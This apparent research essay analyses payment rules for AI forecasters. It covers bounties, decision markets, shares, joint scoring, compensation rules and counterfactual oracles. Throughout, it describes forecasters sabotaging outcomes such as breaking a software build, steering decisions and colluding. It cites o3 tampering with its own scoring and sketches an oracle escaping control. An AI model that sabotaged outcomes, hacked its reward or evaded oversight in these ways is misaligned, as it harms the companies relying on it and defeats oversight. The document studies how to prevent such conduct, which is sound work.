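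The new rule is the negative of the Brier loss plus a bounty of 1 when the release is on time, since 2*p* − *p*² equals 1 − (1 − *p*)². With the Brier score alone, the agent in this example could gain $160 by making either result certain, because the best expected score is convex in the probability of an on-time release. With the bounty added, the best expected score always increases with that probability.

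A smaller bounty would not be enough. Suppose the company offers $500 instead of $1,000, and the agent thinks the release has a 20% chance of being on time. The agent expects to lose $160 through its Brier score and gain $100 from the bounty, for a net loss of $60. If it guaranteed a delay, it would lose nothing. With the logarithmic score, no finite bounty works in every case, because when a delay is close enough to certain, the agent would gain more in score by guaranteeing it than it would give up in expected bounty.

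The rule also gives the agent no incentive to delay the release after the forecast is final. An on-time release always pays 2*p* more than a late one, and 2*p* is never negative. Under the Brier score alone, an agent that had honestly reported a 20% chance of an on-time release would earn more if the release were late.

The bounty gives the agent an incentive to achieve whatever the contract counts as "on time". An agent with access to the code could collect it by shipping on Friday despite knowing of a serious bug. The company would do better to pay for a release that is on time and needs no emergency fix in its first month, though it would then have to wait a month to settle the contract.

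### Why every forecaster needs a separate bounty

If the company used the new rule to run a market, the bounty would be part of both the new and old forecasts' scores, so it would cancel out. A trader who lowered the market's forecast of an on-time release from 80% to 50% would gain $390 from a late release and lose $210 from an on-time one, exactly as in a Brier market, and so would want a delay.

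To prevent this, the company has to give each forecaster a bounty that doesn't cancel. A Brier market that opens at 80% costs the company at most $640, however many people trade, but paying fifty forecasters separately under the new rule could cost $50,000. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of any principal-aligned mechanism, relative to one without this protection, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

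The company could save money by dividing one $1,000 scale among the fifty forecasters, but each would then have only $20 at stake and little reason to study the release. A better way is to check access records to see who can affect the release. If only three of the fifty can, the company could pay those three under the new rule and let the other forty-seven trade in the market. A trader who wanted to bribe one of the three would have to offer about $940 to cover the lost pay and the cost of the sabotage, but the market maker would pay out at most $640. The trader could still win the rest from other traders or in a market elsewhere.

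### When the company is unsure what it wants

So far the company has known that it prefers an on-time release. Suppose instead that it is investigating a possible security flaw, and would prefer a delay if the flaw is real. If forecasters must not gain by harming the company in either case, their expected pay can't depend on the chance of a delay. Only a flat fee meets that condition, and it gives them no reason to forecast well.

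Partial uncertainty is less damaging. The company might know that an on-time release is best without knowing whether a late or a cancelled one is worse. It can still pay forecasters for an honest probability that the release will be on time. But it can't safely pay them for how they divide the remaining probability between late and cancelled, because they might then profit by turning a delay into a cancellation, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues extended their model to cover limits on what forecasters can do and uncertainty about the principal's wishes, and found a similar overpayment result.

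### Forecasts that steer a choice

An adviser with no access to the code can still do harm by talking the company into a bad decision. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single probability, the forecaster gets its best score by saying exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and faces the 90% risk.

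The unit could instead ask for the risk under each option, but, as with the false traffic jam on Route A, nobody would test the forecast for the option it didn't take. The patient's risk of death is 20% with extra care and 90% without it. An honest forecaster therefore has an expected Brier loss of 0.16 if the patient gets the care and 0.09 if not, because the outcome is easier to predict without it. The forecaster does best by reporting 90% without the care and something even higher with it, so that the unit withholds the care and nobody discovers that the second forecast was false.

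A decision-maker might consult one forecaster and always take the option that looks best. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can then guarantee that this option really is the best.

Decision markets have a related problem. Robin Hanson proposed them in 1999 as a set of conditional markets, one for each option, in which the organiser cancels all bets on the options it doesn't take. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply a two-thirds chance that solar will make a profit and a two-fifths chance that wind will. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third.

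If this trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the solar market, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader expects to gain 2/9 of a point under the quadratic score. The trader wants the company to choose solar only because that tests the forecast the trader improved.

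### Choosing at random

The company can remove this incentive by sometimes taking an option it doesn't prefer. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the score for each option by the probability that the decision-maker would take it. If the company takes its less preferred option 5% of the time, it multiplies scores for that option by 20.

In the energy example, an honest trader makes wind the favourite. The company chooses solar only 5% of the time, but it then pays 20 times 2/9, so the solar correction is still worth 2/9 on average. Making solar the favourite would not raise that average, because the company would pay more often but less each time. The false forecast about wind would also cost the trader an average of 0.32, because the company now tests it 5% of the time and multiplies the penalty by 20. The trader has the same incentives as in two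 separate prediction markets that both settle.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can strictly reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being taken. The smaller an option's chance, the larger the payment must be if that option is taken. If the market would ordinarily pay at most $500 for the forecasts on any option, and the company has a budget of $10,000, it must give every option at least a 5% chance. With ten options, it could take its favourite at most 55% of the time.

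A manager would also be unlikely to keep the promise. Once the forecasts are in, the manager has a strong incentive to ignore the random draw and pick the better option. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues relax the requirement slightly by letting the decision-maker set the odds after seeing the forecasts instead of announcing them in advance, provided the forecasters trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the scores will reflect the odds. An operator that makes thousands of small, reversible choices could accept some random choices, but a hospital could not randomly withhold care from patients who are likely to die without it.

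Larger scores can also make sabotage more profitable. Suppose an agent honestly forecasts a 70% chance of delay under a plan that the company has only a 5% chance of choosing, and the company then chooses it. Under a $1,000 Brier score, guaranteeing the delay would raise the agent's expected pay by $120, which is less than the $300 the sabotage costs. Multiplying the score by 20 to offset the 5% chance raises the gain to $2,400. The method makes honest forecasting the best policy only for forecasters who can influence the outcome solely through the decision.

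### Selling the forecaster shares

A company that mainly wants good advice can ask an expert for a recommendation and follow it. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that a payment rule can then strictly reward the expert for recommending the best option and for honestly estimating how much that option is worth to the company on average. The rule can't also strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting the probability of each result without giving the expert a reason to recommend the wrong option.

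The problem is again that some options have more predictable results than others. Suppose the best option could lead to any of ten results with equal probability, while a poor option always leads to the same bad result. An honest expert's expected quadratic score is 0.1 for the best option and 1 for the poor one. Any reward for correctly predicting which result occurs gives the expert an incentive to favor the poor option.

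The rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Each share pays in proportion to how well the project turns out, and the price schedule is the same whichever option the expert recommends. An expert who holds shares wants the project to succeed. If the price rises with each share, the expert keeps buying until the next one costs more than they think it is worth, so the principal can infer the expert's estimate of a share's value from the number bought.

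The bounty rule for the software release already works this way. An agent that reports an 80% chance of an on-time release is in effect buying 1,600 shares that each pay $1 if the release is on time. The share price rises steadily from zero to 80 cents as the agent buys, so the shares cost $640 in total. The agent stops at 80 cents because it thinks a share is worth that much. As before, it gains $960 if the release is on time and loses $640 if it is late.

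Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, the principal should not let anyone sell the shares short, because a short seller would profit when the project goes badly. The trader who lowered the on-time forecast from 80% to 50% stood to profit from that outcome. Without short sales, an expert with bad news can only buy fewer shares, so the price may take longer to reflect the news.

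Shares require a measure of success, and Hudson notes that it is often hard to specify everything one values. A hospital that pays its adviser for each survivor would get advice that ignores pain and disability. Hudson adds that a project may change what the principal wants, or whether the principal can report it accurately. If a company pays an AI adviser according to a manager's satisfaction rating, the adviser can profit by influencing the manager instead of improving the project.

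### Two forecasters in competition

Under Hudson's joint scoring rule, two forecasters each report probabilities for every option. The decision-maker judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts and takes the one that looks best. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the other's or, with more than two forecasters, minus the average of the others' scores. The rule doesn't require anyone to put a value on the outcomes.

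Suppose the forecasters report *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the option taken, and the true probability is *q*. Under the Brier rule, the first forecaster's expected score is

(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)²,

and the second forecaster's is the same amount with the opposite sign. The term *q*(1 − *q*), which made predictable outcomes attractive, is part of both losses and cancels. Neither forecaster can change the other's report, so each does best by being honest about the option taken. If both are honest, they score zero whichever option that is, and neither gains by steering the choice.

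If one forecaster in the intensive care unit says that extra care leads to a 95% risk of death and the other honestly says 20%, the unit relies on the lower figure and provides the care. The dishonest forecaster then loses an average of 0.5625 to the honest one. If both say 95%, the unit withholds the care and both can score zero, but either could do better by switching to 20%. Understating the risk also fails. A forecaster who claims that the risk without extra care is only 10% gets the unit to withhold it, then loses an average of 0.64 to a rival who honestly said 90%.

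Hudson proves that this reasoning holds for any number of options and outcomes if both forecasters know the true probabilities. When neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision-maker takes the option it would have taken if it also knew those probabilities, and both forecasters report honestly on that option.

Forecasts for the options not chosen may still be wrong, within limits. Suppose the true risk is 20% with extra care and 25% without it. If one forecaster claims that the risk without it is above 30%, the other can report just under 20%, cause the unit to withhold the care, and win because its error is smaller. A rival can therefore punish a lie of more than five points. But if the true risk without extra care is 90%, the rival would have to be wrong by 70 points to make the unit withhold it, so even a large lie can go unpunished. These errors matter little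 for the immediate decision, but a developer should not train another model on forecasts for options that nobody took.

Decision-makers who want honest forecasts for more options can choose at random among several good options. Unlike in a decision market, they never have to risk choosing an option they consider terrible. They can also search a long list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half contains the better choice, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

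The uniqueness theorem shows that zero-sum rules of this form are the only symmetric scoring rules that can provide these guarantees for every set of preferences the decision-maker might have. Paying each of two forecasters for accuracy is therefore not enough, since both would still prefer the predictable option. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem doesn't rule out bounties or shares, because those rules treat some outcomes as better than others.

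### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the joint rule in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take an action the better the forecast for that action fit those preferences. Hudson trained the forecasting models so that they could learn how their reports affected the decision, which gave them an opportunity to manipulate it.

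The group of models trained only for their own accuracy became the most accurate of any group on the actions the decision-maker took, because they steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. An operator that checked only the forecasts it could score would have picked these models as the best.

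Hudson trained other models under the joint rule, either against an exact copy of themselves or against a slightly different version made by randomly switching off parts of the network. With both methods, accuracy across all actions kept improving, and so did the decision-maker's results. The differences from the first group were statistically significant.

Hudson also tried to retrain models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Making a model compete against an exact copy of itself reduced manipulation about as much as removing its influence over the decision during training. Competing against a slightly different version reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the influence, and the decision-maker did better as a result. The main findings held when Hudson used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, added more forecasters, or averaged the forecasts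 instead of using the more favourable one.

These experiments show that ordinary training can find the honest solution that the theorem describes. They are weaker evidence about large AI systems, because the models were small, the choices were simple, and the experiments were designed to make manipulation possible.

### Unequal information, collusion and sabotage

The theorem assumes that both forecasters have the same information. If one has better information about an option, it can outscore its rival on that option, so it has an incentive to steer the decision-maker toward it. Suppose release plan A has a 60% chance of being on time and plan B has a 55% chance. Both forecasters have the correct figure for A, but only one has it for B. The other estimates B's chance at 20%. If the better-informed forecaster reports 61% for B, the company will choose B, the slightly worse plan. That forecaster's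 error is six points and its rival's is 35, so with a $1,000 scale its expected gain is about $119.

Two copies of one AI model with the same data would have nearly equal information, but they might also coordinate. Their scores always add up to zero, so copies that care about their combined score neither gain nor lose under the rule by lying together. If both falsely forecast a 95% risk when extra care is given, both can score zero, and an outside reward of $1 for withholding the care would be enough to make the lie worthwhile. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson proves that a variant of the rule that averages the forecasts still works when groups of forecasters cooperate, but the proof includes only their scores, not outside rewards.

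An operator could use models from two developers, which would probably make coordination harder, but the models would also be more likely to have different information. The operator could instead split the job between an adviser, which recommends an option and receives shares in the result, and a separate forecaster, which predicts what that option will lead to and receives an ordinary score. This doesn't require equal information, but the operator would again have to measure success.

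Like other relative scores, the joint rule rewards a forecaster with access to the code for causing an outcome that its rival thought unlikely. If the rival reports a 20% chance of delay, the forecaster can earn $640 on a $1,000 scale by secretly breaking the build, compared with $160 under the ordinary Brier score. Paying each forecaster a $2,000 bounty for an on-time release would remove the incentive, but the company would have to say which outcome it wants, and the joint rule was supposed to make that unnecessary.

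### Side bets and outside interests

All of these rules assume that the forecaster cares only about what the principal pays it. Under the bounty rule, a forecaster that can cause a delay for free would profit from doing so if it already held enough "late" contracts on another exchange. If the release has an 80% chance of being on time, sabotage costs the forecaster $640 in pay, so it needs more than 800 contracts to profit. If the chance is only 10%, it loses $10 in pay and needs just over 100 contracts.

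Raising the bounty by $500 raises both thresholds by 500 contracts, since it has the same effect as giving the agent 500 "on time" contracts. But the company can't choose a safe amount without knowing how many contracts the agent holds. A large public exchange may let the agent buy more than any bounty could offset.

If the company does know about a forecaster's outside interest, it can adjust the forecaster's pay to cancel it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a rented banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if the hall is rented. If the kickback is $100, the mayor can deduct $100 from the forecaster's pay whenever the ceremony is in the hall. The two amounts cancel, so an ordinary scoring rule then works. Boutilier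 calls this a compensation rule.

If the mayor knows the size of the kickback only roughly, the forecaster may still lie when the honest forecast is close to the mayor's threshold. Suppose the kickback is really $120, which leaves $20 after the deduction, and the mayor rents the hall when the chance of rain is above 50%. With a $1,000 Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is 40% can report just over 50%, lose about $10 in expected score and gain the $20. Lying loses money if the honest forecast is more than about 14 points below the threshold, or about 4.5 points with a $10,000 score. The mayor loses little from lies this close to the threshold, because the two venues are then almost equally good.

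In Boutilier's example, the forecaster cannot affect whether it rains. If a forecaster can also change the event it predicts, the compensation has to offset every gain it could make by doing so, including gains from bets it places after the company has set the forecaster's pay.

| Payment rule | What it deters | What it costs | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | False forecasts by someone with no influence | The score | Sabotage, steering toward predictable options, side bets |
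| Brier score plus a bounty for the good outcome | Sabotage, before or after the forecast | A full bounty for every forecaster | Meeting the contract's wording but not its purpose, side bets larger than the lost pay |
| Random choice, with scores divided by the odds | Lying to steer the decision | Some bad decisions and some very large payments | Sabotage with a larger reward, side bets, a decision-maker who breaks the promise |
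| Shares in the project | Bad recommendations and sabotage | Part of the project's value, and no strict reward for detailed forecasts | Manipulating the measure of success, short positions held elsewhere |
| Joint scoring of two forecasters | Lying to steer the decision, without valuing the outcomes | A second, equally informed forecaster | Sabotage, unequal information, collusion for even a small outside reward |
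| Compensation for a known outside interest | Lying to serve that interest | Enough money to cancel the interest | Hidden interests, later side bets, forecasters who can change the event |

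## Whether AI forecasters have the means and the motive

Random choices and bounties for every forecaster are expensive, so an operator needs some idea of how likely an AI forecaster is to interfere with outcomes. To interfere, a forecaster needs means, such as skill, money, access or the ability to persuade people, and a motive, which could come from its instructions or training.

### Forecasting skill

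AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In the summer of 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on forecasting world events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that two AI systems finished ahead of all 600 or more human entrants. Mantic, the forecasting company that wrote the post, built one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that people took the top two places in the previous Cup and an AI came third. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins.

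In a separate Metaculus comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so only the best bots come this close. The Forecasting Research Institute reaches a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

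The skill that produces good forecasts could also help an agent find events that a small push would decide, and predict how people would respond to the push. A good forecast doesn't change an event by itself, but accuracy earns trust, and managers are more likely to act on a forecast they trust.

A skilled agent can also make money honestly, though this works better early in a market's life than late. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten leading models of late 2025 on 150 Kalshi markets, asking for forecasts at five points in each market's life without showing them the price. Just after the markets opened, four of the models beat the price when they could search the web. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier loss about 17% below the market's. Shortly before the markets closed, all ten did worse than the price, and Claude's loss was 83% above the market's.

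Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and newer models may do better. Still, an agent told to keep making money will probably find fewer honest ways to do so as a market matures and its price comes to reflect the public information. An agent that plans to break the build doesn't face this problem, because no other trader knows its plan.

Cheap models also make large-scale forecasting possible. Mantic's trained model produced 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for the companies in the S&P 500, under 50 scenarios. It was roughly as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. An agent could use a model like this to search thousands of contracts for the few outcomes it could change cheaply.

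### Automated trading

Software does a lot of the trading on prediction markets, but the available figures don't show how much. Chepkova (2026) reported in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* that a review of Polymarket's leaderboard found that 14 of the 20 most profitable wallets were bots. The review didn't measure bots' share of all trading.

*Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) tracked 971 active Polymarket wallets that its screen had picked out as possibly skilled. Between October 6 and October 13, 2026, they made 3,380,953 purchases and sales, an average of about 3,480 per wallet, or roughly one every three minutes, day and night. Software probably placed many of these trades, although a few very fast wallets could account for most of the total.

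Outsiders can see even less on Kalshi. Its trade reports don't identify users, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026), so nobody can use them to count accounts or bots. From January 2024 to March 2026, Kalshi handled about $24.4 billion of trading and Polymarket $28.4 billion, so nearly half of their combined volume can't be analyzed this way.

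Many of the profitable bots don't forecast events. Chepkova describes one that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 in a month by trading fifteen-minute cryptocurrency contracts. It bought whenever Polymarket's prices lagged behind those on cryptocurrency exchanges. A bot like that can't delay a software release, but it might be able to move a settlement price. The late Bitcoin purchases that Dai and colleagues found required money, accounts on two exchanges and good timing.

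Agents built on language models have also started trading. One of them, Polystrat, trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. If an owner gives such an agent an email account or access to code, it can both bet on an event and try to influence it. That combination matters more for outcome manipulation than the share of trades that bots make.

### Persuasion

An agent with no access to the code could still try to talk the release manager into a delay. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in online debates when it had basic personal information about the people it was debating. But a trader profits only if people act differently, and changing their opinions may not be enough.

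To swing a large election, an AI would have to change what many thousands of people do. But a software release may depend on one manager, whom an AI agent can openly try to persuade. "The payment code needs another week of testing" sounds like ordinary advice, whether or not the agent holds contracts that pay out if the release is late. The company can at least keep the messages and check later whether the advice was sound.

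### Where a motive could come from

In the sense that matters here, an AI system has a motive to change an outcome if the process that selects its actions favours those that change it, even if the system has no greed or ill will.

A planner that maximises its score would compare its expected pay from forecasting honestly with its expected pay from changing the outcome. Suppose a release has a 20% chance of being late, and the company pays $1,000 times one minus the Brier loss. An honest forecast earns $840 on average. If the planner fixed enough bugs to make an on-time release 95% likely, its expected pay would rise to about $953. Software is usually easier to break reliably than to repair, so breaking the build might make a delay 99% likely, which would raise expected pay to about $990. If the planner subtracts nothing for the work or for the harm to customers, it will break the build.

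Language models have not behaved much like this planner in simulated markets. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) told models to maximise their total profit without mentioning competition or collusion. Of the nine they tested in a pricing game without further training, only one punished a rival for undercutting it. Most of the agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one. Stronger models have appeared since and may follow through on their plans more often.

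An operator can also give an AI forecaster the motive directly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market on quiz questions in which some of the models were told to bet against the truth. The market picked the right answer 59.6% of the time with one honest agent and nine that had these instructions, compared with 67.6% with ten honest agents. The models were small and the bets were harmless, but the models followed an order to manipulate a price. An owner who only tells a model to make money gives a vaguer order, but should still be held responsible for the trades that result.

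Selection can produce interference even if no owner asks for it. Suppose a pool of trading agents includes some that happen to interfere with outcomes, and those agents start with 1% of the money. They earn 10% a week, the honest agents earn 2%, and all reinvest their winnings. After a year, the interfering agents will hold about a third of the money. An owner who regularly copies the most profitable agents and shuts down the rest would speed this up. Position limits would slow it down, because an agent that can't place larger bets can't keep compounding its winnings.

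### Training on live and resolved questions

Training works similarly, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) made the best-known early version of this argument in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A news recommender causes such a shift when its recommendations change what readers like or drive some of them away. If the remaining readers are easier to predict, the recommender's accuracy improves.

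Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this with a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent in effect plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward but raises the next one. They trained agents only on the current reward, so the agents should have learned to defect. Then they added an outer loop that compared several agents over longer periods and replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. Some agents then learned to cooperate, because the outer loop favoured agents that had improved their own future conditions. In a simulated recommendation system, this kind of outer loop also raised performance partly by changing the users.

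The same incentive can be written out for a forecaster trained with the Brier loss. As before, *p* is the forecast, *f*(*p*) is the true probability after people react to it, and *s* is the slope of *f*. When the forecast rises slightly, the expected loss changes at a rate of

2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *s*(1 − 2*p*).

The first term pushes the forecast towards the truth. The second rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome, and is zero when *s* is zero.

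On a question that has already resolved, *s* is zero for every forecast because the model can't change the answer. Most training uses such questions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and rewarded it for the probability it gave to the real outcome. For its later model, Mantic generated 45,000 questions from the news. The model could search only for information available when each question was asked, so it couldn't look up the answer.

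Training of this kind doesn't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes, but it also doesn't remove any motive to do so that the model already has. Training on open questions, as in *FutureWorld*, can reward influence directly.

How quickly a model would learn to use its influence depends on how much it has. In the bank-run example, lowering the forecast from 10% to 9% reduces the expected Brier loss by about 0.003. The loss on a single forecast varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.24. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 100,000 forecasts at 10% and another 100,000 at 9%. At *FutureWorld*'s rate of 2,000 forecasts a day, that would take more than three months of training.

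Direct control gives a much clearer signal. If a release has a 20% chance of being late and the agent can guarantee it is on time, its average loss falls by 0.16. About 18 forecasts of each kind would be enough to detect that drop. These figures are only a rough guide to training, since a learning algorithm doesn't run a statistical test, but they suggest that developers should worry more about an agent with commit rights than about one whose forecasts slightly affect its readers.

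An agent also has to try something before training can reinforce it. Tran and Yu found that none of their trained language models learned to wage a price war against a rival that kept cheating, although doing so would have been profitable. The models hardly ever tried it. When the researchers forced them to wage price wars during training, the models learned to do so, but in three out of four runs they mostly did it in situations like the ones where they had been forced to. Similarly, a forecasting agent that never tries to break a build may never learn that doing so would increase its reward.

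But an agent may have learned in training to change outcomes. Developers reward coding agents for making tests pass, which the agents do by changing the code. If a company asks such an agent whether the tests will pass by Friday, the question resembles the tasks in which the agent was rewarded for making them pass. This habit would often help the company, since the agent would fix the code. It could also lead the agent to edit the tests, which is a form of settlement manipulation.

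There is evidence that AI agents will tamper with how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked OpenAI's model o3 to write fast code. The model instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and stopped the system from timing the code accurately. This case makes it unsafe to assume that an agent won't interfere with its own scoring, but it doesn't show that a forecaster would sabotage an event, because the model wasn't forecasting or betting.

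### What the experiments on trading agents found

If two agents keep their prices high, they may be punishing each other for price cuts, or each may simply have learned to charge a lot. Tran and Yu devised a way to tell these apart. They copy a running market, keeping the same random draws, and make one agent in the copy cut its price for one period. They then compare its rival's behaviour in the two markets. If both agents charge 1.81 and one is made to drop to 1.63, a rival that enforces the high price might also drop to 1.63.

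They applied the test to small language models trained by reinforcement learning. A model trained against copies of itself learned a fixed markup that kept its price near the competitive level, and it did not react to its rival. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its price high, but it did not respond when another firm undercut it. A model trained against a rival that cheated learned to match price cuts.

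Tran and Yu paired each of the last two models with a copy of itself. Both pairs earned about the same profit, close to what a cartel would make, so an observer could not have told the two kinds of agent apart by profit alone. Only the model trained against a cheater enforced the high price, and a firm that cut its price by 10% lost money in just four of nine training runs. In further runs, firms could still profit from cuts of up to 5%.

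Their trading game also produced a false alarm. One trained model earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would, but it traded exactly the same way when it had no rival. It had learned to order a quantity equal to the asset value stated in its prompt, so high profits are weak evidence of strategy.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B $100 each to trade on 50 two-choice quiz questions, in a market with a logarithmic scoring rule. The correlation between any two copies' errors averaged 0.70. If *N* forecasters have an error correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

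*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4. The market was right 67.6% of the time, while a single copy working alone was right 70.2% of the time. Increasing the number of copies to 40 made no clear difference.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. The correlation between different companies' models was lower, at about 0.40. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, so models may share fewer errors when forecasting real events.

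By this formula, the 50 accounts run by copies of one model in the earlier release market would also be worth about 1.4 independent opinions. The result makes it more plausible that copies would share a habit of interfering, though Begin and colleagues measured only the models' answers and trades. Shared errors don't show that copies would cooperate or value one another's winnings.

### An experiment with both a stake and the means to act

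None of the experiments described here gave a forecasting agent both a stake in an event and a way to change it. In Tran and Yu's trading game, a random draw set the asset's value. The questions used by Begin and colleagues had fixed answers, and the agents in *FutureWorld* could only search the web.

A researcher could fill this gap with simulated software projects. Each project would have a deadline, some known bugs and a realistic chance of being late. An agent would forecast whether each release would be late, under one of four conditions assigned at random.

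| | Can only read the code | Can also merge changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Shows how often releases are late without the agent's help | Shows the effect of ordinary help and honest mistakes |
| 1,000 "late" contracts | Should match the flat-fee result, unless the agent has found another way to affect the release | Shows whether the stake changes what the agent does with its access |

The researcher should assign the contracts at random instead of letting the agent choose them. An agent that expects a delay would buy "late" contracts, so releases would tend to be late when it held them even if it did nothing to delay them. With random assignment, the agent's knowledge can't explain a difference in release timing.

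All four conditions are necessary because an agent with access will probably do some good. Suppose 20% of releases are late when the agent can only read the code, whatever its stake. With access and a flat fee, the rate is 15% because the agent fixes some bugs. With access and "late" contracts, the rate is 30%. The stake therefore adds 15 percentage points, but a comparison with the read-only agents would show an increase of only 10. Detecting the 15-point effect with 80% probability would take about 230 simulated releases in each condition.

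The researcher could reduce that number by starting all four conditions from copies of the same project, with the same random draws, as Tran and Yu did. This works best with models run on the researcher's own machines. When Tran and Yu ran models on their own machines, identical copies gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, compared with only 23% to 45% through OpenAI's online service.

The researcher should measure more than late releases. An agent might leave a bug unfixed, so the researcher should plant known bugs and record how many it finds but doesn't repair. It might also change the release tag, so the project needs a separate record of the true release time that the agent can't edit. To test persuasion, the researcher could remove the agent's access to the code and have it write to a simulated manager who decides whether to ship. Some runs should include an agent explicitly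 told to cause a delay. If the measurements don't detect that agent's sabotage, finding none in the other runs would be weak evidence that none occurred.

A language model may not treat contracts in a simulation as a stake at all. One version of the experiment could tell the agent to maximise the value of its account. Another could use the account's value as the reward in training. A third could train the agent only on releases that have already resolved, then put it through the same four conditions. If the training argument is right, live training should raise the rate of sabotage more than training on resolved questions. Since agents learn only what they try, the researcher should also force a few acts of sabotage into some of the live training and check whether the agent keeps committing sabotage afterwards.

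Varying how many contracts the agent holds would show whether it follows the break-even test. If it sabotages releases when it holds 1,000 contracts but not when it holds 10, it is probably weighing the payoff against the downside. If it sabotages them equally often however many it holds, it is more likely acting from habit, and position limits would do little to stop it.

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, so the researcher could repeat the experiment on a real but unimportant event, such as whether a nightly batch of tests on a spare server finishes before 6 a.m. The agent would have real access to the server, and a late finish would harm nobody.

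## Training and deploying an AI forecaster that gains nothing from influence

The obvious precaution is to give a forecaster no tools, since an agent without access to the code, for example, cannot break a software build. This is the idea behind an oracle AI, which only answers questions. Researchers have proposed oracles as a way to use AI systems that might otherwise be dangerous, because a system with a single output channel seems easier to control than one that can send email and move money.

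An AI that only answers questions still affects the world, because people act on its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) plan for the worst case, in which the oracle gets its highest reward by escaping and at least one of its possible answers would lead someone to let it out. Ordinary forecasters pose a milder version of this problem. The newspaper's AI in the bank-run example had no tools and no interest in escaping, but it scored best by announcing that a run was certain, which helped to cause one.

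### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main design is the counterfactual oracle. The oracle commits to an answer, and a random draw then determines whether anyone will see it. If the draw hides the answer, an automated system waits for the outcome, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule and gives the reward. Otherwise, the operator ends the session with a reward of zero and only then reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers, because it can earn a reward only when no one sees its answer.

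In the earlier example, every forecast was wrong because the manager added staff whenever the forecast chance of a delay was above 50%, which cut the actual chance from 70% to 20%. An AI scored on its published forecasts would do best by announcing 50%, which is always off by either 20 or 30 points.

Suppose the company instead hides a random 1% of its forecasts and pays the oracle only for those, at $1,000 times (1 − Brier loss). A manager who sees no forecast brings in no extra staff, so the chance of a delay stays at 70%. If the oracle announces 70%, its expected payment is $790 if the forecast is hidden, or $7.90 before the draw. Announcing 20% would lower the expected payment before the draw to $5.40. The company can multiply the payments by 100 to match the stakes of an ordinary score.

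In the other 99% of cases, the manager reads "70%", adds staff and probably ships on time. The forecast will look inaccurate once the result is known, but it gave the manager an estimate of what would happen without extra staff. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about risks want self-defeating forecasts.

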